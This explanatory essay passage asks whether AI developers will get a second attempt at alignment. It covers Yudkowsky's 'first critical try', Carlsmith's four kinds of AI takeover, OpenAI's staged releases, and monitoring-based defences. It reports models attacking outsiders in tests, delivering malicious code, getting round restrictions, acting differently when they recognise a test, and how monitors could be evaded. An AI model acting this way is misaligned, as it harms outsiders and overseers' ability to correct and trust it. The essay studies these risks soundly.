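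Researchers have particular trouble judging whether newer models are safer. In AISI's scenarios, later Claude models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

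A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, and may attack because it expects to hurt nobody. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, and in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also described the real internet as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing around it is real.

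## Will the developers of advanced AI get a second attempt?

After each of the 2026 incidents, developers could study what their models had done and train them again. The strongest case for fixing every theoretical flaw in AI assumes that developers will no longer be able to do this once a system can defeat attempts to correct it. They would then be like the space probe's programmer. If developers of advanced AI could still recover from its failures, they would be more like the airlines in Bishop's model, which ground their aircraft and repair the software.

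### The first critical try

The argument's usual name comes from Yudkowsky. In a 2022 passage quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), he wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they operate an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it had the wrong aims. He agreed that they could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but he thought most of the danger came from being unable to learn from a large enough mistake after that point. He expected that people with unlimited retries would work out which ideas were right within a hundred years.

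*The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why tests on weaker systems might not be enough. MIRI is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, and expects many of its problems to be absent from AI that is too weak to be dangerous. It compares testing to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to decide whether to trust them with great power in real life. An AI with hostile goals but no chance of taking over has good reason to behave well until it gets one. Researchers could therefore test their theory of its behavior only once under real conditions.

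MIRI's claim that you would learn nothing from the board game goes too far. Bad behaviour in a test can be strong evidence even if good behaviour is only weak evidence, so you would learn a lot if the candidate cheated while you were watching.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review points out that they don't think alignment is impossible. They believe that if people could fail enough times and still try again, they could solve it by trial and error, just as the pioneers of flight learned by jumping off hilltops and sometimes dying.

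The argument needs four premises:

1. Developers will at some point run an AI, or a group of AIs, that could defeat every attempt to correct it.
2. If its goals are wrong, it will use that ability, and people will not recover.
3. Its situation will differ so much from earlier tests that good behaviour in them is weak evidence of what it will do.
4. Developers will run it before they understand it well enough to manage without such evidence.

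A comment on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), almost certainly by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes critical tries from first tries. A try is "critical" if failure would be unacceptable, and "first" if it differs in important ways from earlier tries. When astronauts fly to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip, the flight is critical for them but hardly a first try. So the argument requires an AI that could take over and that is also unlike the AIs developers have already tested.

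### Lessons from space probes

Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay because he thought people kept mistaking his claim for the sillier claim that developers can learn nothing from earlier AIs. His examples are projects whose builders learned a great deal beforehand and still failed.

NASA's engineers could send new software to the Viking 1 lander by radio, so they had a way to correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982, when the lander had been on Mars for six years, they sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

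NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the physics, but its ground tests could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky thinks that moving from today's AI to superintelligence will change conditions far more than moving from ground tests to spaceflight did, and that developers understand the inside of an AI much less well than NASA understood space.

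Viking 1 is weaker support than Yudkowsky suggests, because the lander had already worked for six years before it was lost. Its loss does show that engineers should be strictest about faults in the systems they use to correct other faults. For an AI developer, those are the monitors, the ability to pause a model and the retraining process. Even a developer who expects plenty of second attempts has reason to fix exotic flaws in these systems. Mars Observer shows that careful tests can miss a fatal fault, but a single lost probe is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

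Yudkowsky also discusses the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to respond. In 1940 Germany attacked through the forest and France fell. France could recover from losing many small battles, but after it lost the war, its government could not go back and extend the fortifications. Likewise, developers who recover from hundreds of small AI failures may still be unable to recover from a large one.

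### Four kinds of takeover

Carlsmith points out that people face critical tries all the time without worrying. When you sip from a new bottle of water, you assume it contains no deadly poison, and you won't learn from your mistake if it does. You drink it anyway because the assumption is almost certainly true. People also get some complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, after practising in similar enough conditions. Having only one attempt is therefore most worrying when failure is fairly likely and practice doesn't help enough.

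Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first time that AIs gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Who could take over | What has to happen | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | It tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs together | They all try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain one another, and stop them coordinating |
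| Several AIs separately, within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder, because stopping them coordinating isn't enough |
| Several AIs separately, over a long time | They all seek power, but not necessarily at once | Correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI could ever take over alone. The obvious way is to use other powerful AIs to restrain each one, but then all of them together might be able to take over. He expects that some group of AIs will probably be able to do this eventually if development continues unabated.

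Several AIs could seek power at the same time without communicating. Suppose people could cope with nine AI systems seeking power in the same month but not with ten, and each of the ten has a 10% chance of doing so. If they act independently, the chance that all ten do it is one in 10 billion. But if there is a 1% chance of a war that would lead all of them to try, the chance of disaster is at least 1%. Carlsmith mentions wars and natural disasters as possible triggers, and thinks one AI's visible attempt could also prompt others. AIs trained in the same way might also share a flaw, as the three flight computers in Taipei did.

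Developers might not know when they had reached the critical point. The likelihood of a successful takeover is a matter of degree, so they could release a series of AIs, each a little more likely to succeed than the one before. A commenter on the essay thought that people might also lose control gradually, without any AI gaining a decisive advantage, because they would choose not to stop a process that was going badly. In that case, developers would have a second attempt but wouldn't use it.

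### Learning from survivable failures

OpenAI used to expect AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress were like that, developers could only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as the company did when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and that developers can make each one safe by learning from the last. OpenAI therefore releases its models in stages, which is close to what Wildavsky recommended.

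OpenAI calls the lessons "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and MIRI could agree with that. Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, objected to the statement for another reason. He thought it biased OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. That would be a bad rule for the first AI able to defeat attempts to correct it, because there might be no such evidence before a disaster.

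A year later, OpenAI had an example of its approach working. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got round restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

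This is good evidence that developers get second attempts now. But OpenAI had to be able to notice the failures and pause the model, and developers would lose those abilities with a critical system. The replays also used known failures, so they don't show how well the safeguards handle new ones.

*Continuity Assumptions* argues that gradual progress should help by producing systems "somewhere in between", such as AIs that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Researchers could study deception in these systems while it was still survivable. Yudkowsky answers that gradual progress can still cross a line beyond which failures are fatal. German troops also crossed the Ardennes gradually, but France had no time to learn from the first battalion before the next one arrived. Gradual progress makes it more likely that a problem will appear early in a weak form, but a fix for the weak form may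 not work on the strong one.

The Alignment Newsletter summarised some older interviews with four researchers who were optimistic that developers would solve such problems. One of them, Rohin Shah, who also wrote the summary, thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra help from people focused on the long-term future. He said developers would see the problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build a hostile AI. But he put the chance of disaster at 70% if progress was sudden, though he was very unsure of this figure. Together, his numbers imply that he gave sudden progress a chance of at most 14% (0.10 / 0.70), so his optimism depended heavily on progress being gradual.

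Shah thought he probably also disagreed with pessimists about whether researchers would really solve the problems or apply a "bandaid fix" that didn't work on stronger systems. KataGo's developer applied something like a bandaid fix by training it on known positions. OpenAI's retraining might be a bandaid or a real solution, and replaying old failures can't show which.

### Alarms and rivals

Boaz Barak, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, prefers detection and cites a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who remarked that alarms, not locks, keep houses safe from burglars. Suppose an AI refuses 90% of a terrorist's requests for help. After 20 independent attempts, the terrorist has about an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. But a monitor that detects only 10% of the requests also has about an 88% chance of catching the terrorist in those 20 attempts.

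The advantage disappears if the AI needs only one act, because the monitor then has just a 10% chance of noticing it. An AI that had learned what the monitor overlooks could reduce that chance further. People also have to be able to act on the alarm, so they would need to detect the wrong goals before the AI could stop them from correcting it. This again raises the question of whether weaker systems reveal those goals.

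Barak expects people to survive a hostile superintelligence because the damage something can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea, which is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs, might have ruled the world with them 200 years ago, but it can't now because other countries are stronger. Similarly, defenders could contain hostile AIs as long as their own AIs were more powerful. He accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals would destroy humanity if it wanted to.

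Yudkowsky objects that the AIs in such schemes would negotiate a deal among themselves that left people out, and that people couldn't try again if this happened. Barak answers the danger of one rogue AI well, but his answer is weaker for Carlsmith's case of several AIs acting together, because the defence depends on most of the AIs having the right goals.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of Yudkowsky's premises. In 2025 they argued that AI is a normal technology and that its effects will probably take decades to spread, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect that an AI will have to be shown to work in less important tasks before anyone trusts it with critical decisions. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to absorb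 many kinds of failure. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies could make society more fragile.

Slow adoption would give developers more time to learn, but an AI with the wrong goals could still do well in less important work. Yudkowsky compares such a test to lending someone ten dollars to see whether you can trust them with a billion. The 2026 incidents are also a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because models broke into outside systems that nobody had entrusted to them.

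### More than one critical attempt

Critics of the argument sometimes reply that no single system will be decisive. This may be true, but it is not reassuring if developers have to succeed with several systems instead of one. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If each try independently has a two-in-three chance of success, the chance that two tries both succeed is only 44%. To keep the total risk below 10% over five tries, developers would need to keep the risk of each to about 2%.

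Kokotajlo also describes how developers could avoid some of these tries. They could gain earlier experience by testing the AI in conditions very similar to real use, if they could stop the AI from recognising the test. They could make a try less critical by adding monitors and backups, and by paying AIs to cooperate. He also hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to catch a failure before it becomes fatal.

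Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's essay that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, but that developers can substantially reduce it by preparing with weaker AIs. They could use these AIs to test safety methods, strengthen the world's defences and do some of the safety research. He thinks he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how much this would help. For example, if a critical AI had a 50% chance of causing disaster without preparation, removing a tenth of the risk would leave 45%, while removing nine tenths would leave 5%. Developers would have learned from weaker systems in either case. Yudkowsky's historical examples show that people can learn a lot and still not enough, but he can't use them to estimate how much of the risk from AI preparation would remove. Marks doesn't give an estimate either.

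How much developers learn will depend partly on how much time they have. Kokotajlo thinks a leading company might pause for a month to make its AI safer, but not for a year. In several exercises run by the AI Futures Project, the AIs warned their companies that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, but the chief executives overruled them because rivals were catching up. These were simulations, so they show the scenario is plausible but not how likely it is. OpenAI did pause its long-running model in 2026, although only a limited number of its own staff were using it.

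Shah was less worried about competition. He reasoned that a company would gain only a little power by going faster and would slightly raise the chance of its own extinction, so going faster is not worth it. This argument holds only if the companies believe the danger is real, and he said he would worry more if they disagreed about it. A company that doubts the danger may keep releasing new models while it investigates a failure.

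### Evidence that would favour each side

Lawfare's review of the book argues that the risk of extinction depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Researchers can already collect evidence on the last question.

Developers could start by checking whether a safety method developed on one generation of models works on the next without changes. They could publish a forecast before training each new model and compare it with the results. If the method often failed, that would support Yudkowsky's view, and nobody would have had to build a dangerous AI to find out. If it worked on ten new generations in a row, that would support OpenAI's view. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to developers' past projects, the method would still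 have a one-in-12 chance of failing on the eleventh. That estimate assumes that the eleventh generation is no more different from the tenth than the tenth was from the ninth, which Yudkowsky denies.

Developers would also have to compare models' behaviour in real use, since newer models often recognise tests. If misconduct fell in tests but not in monitored use, some of the apparent progress would not be real. Another bad sign would be a fault that kept returning in new forms after developers had corrected it, as KataGo's vulnerability to ring attacks did.

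Paul Christiano, another of the researchers interviewed, said he might change his mind if an AI that had seemed well behaved turned on people without causing a catastrophe. This would be evidence that training can produce hostile goals, as Yudkowsky expects, but it would also show that people can get a warning they survive, as OpenAI expects. The 2026 incidents were a weaker warning because they showed recklessness rather than hostility.

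Both sides would need to say in advance what they expect. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, according to the references in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The complaint in their title is similar to Herley's about security advice. A pessimist can say after any number of safe AI generations that the critical one hasn't arrived, and an optimist can treat every failure that people survive as proof that they are learning. Companies' responses to a failure are easier to check, including how long they pause, whether their rivals wait, and whether they find the cause before they start again.
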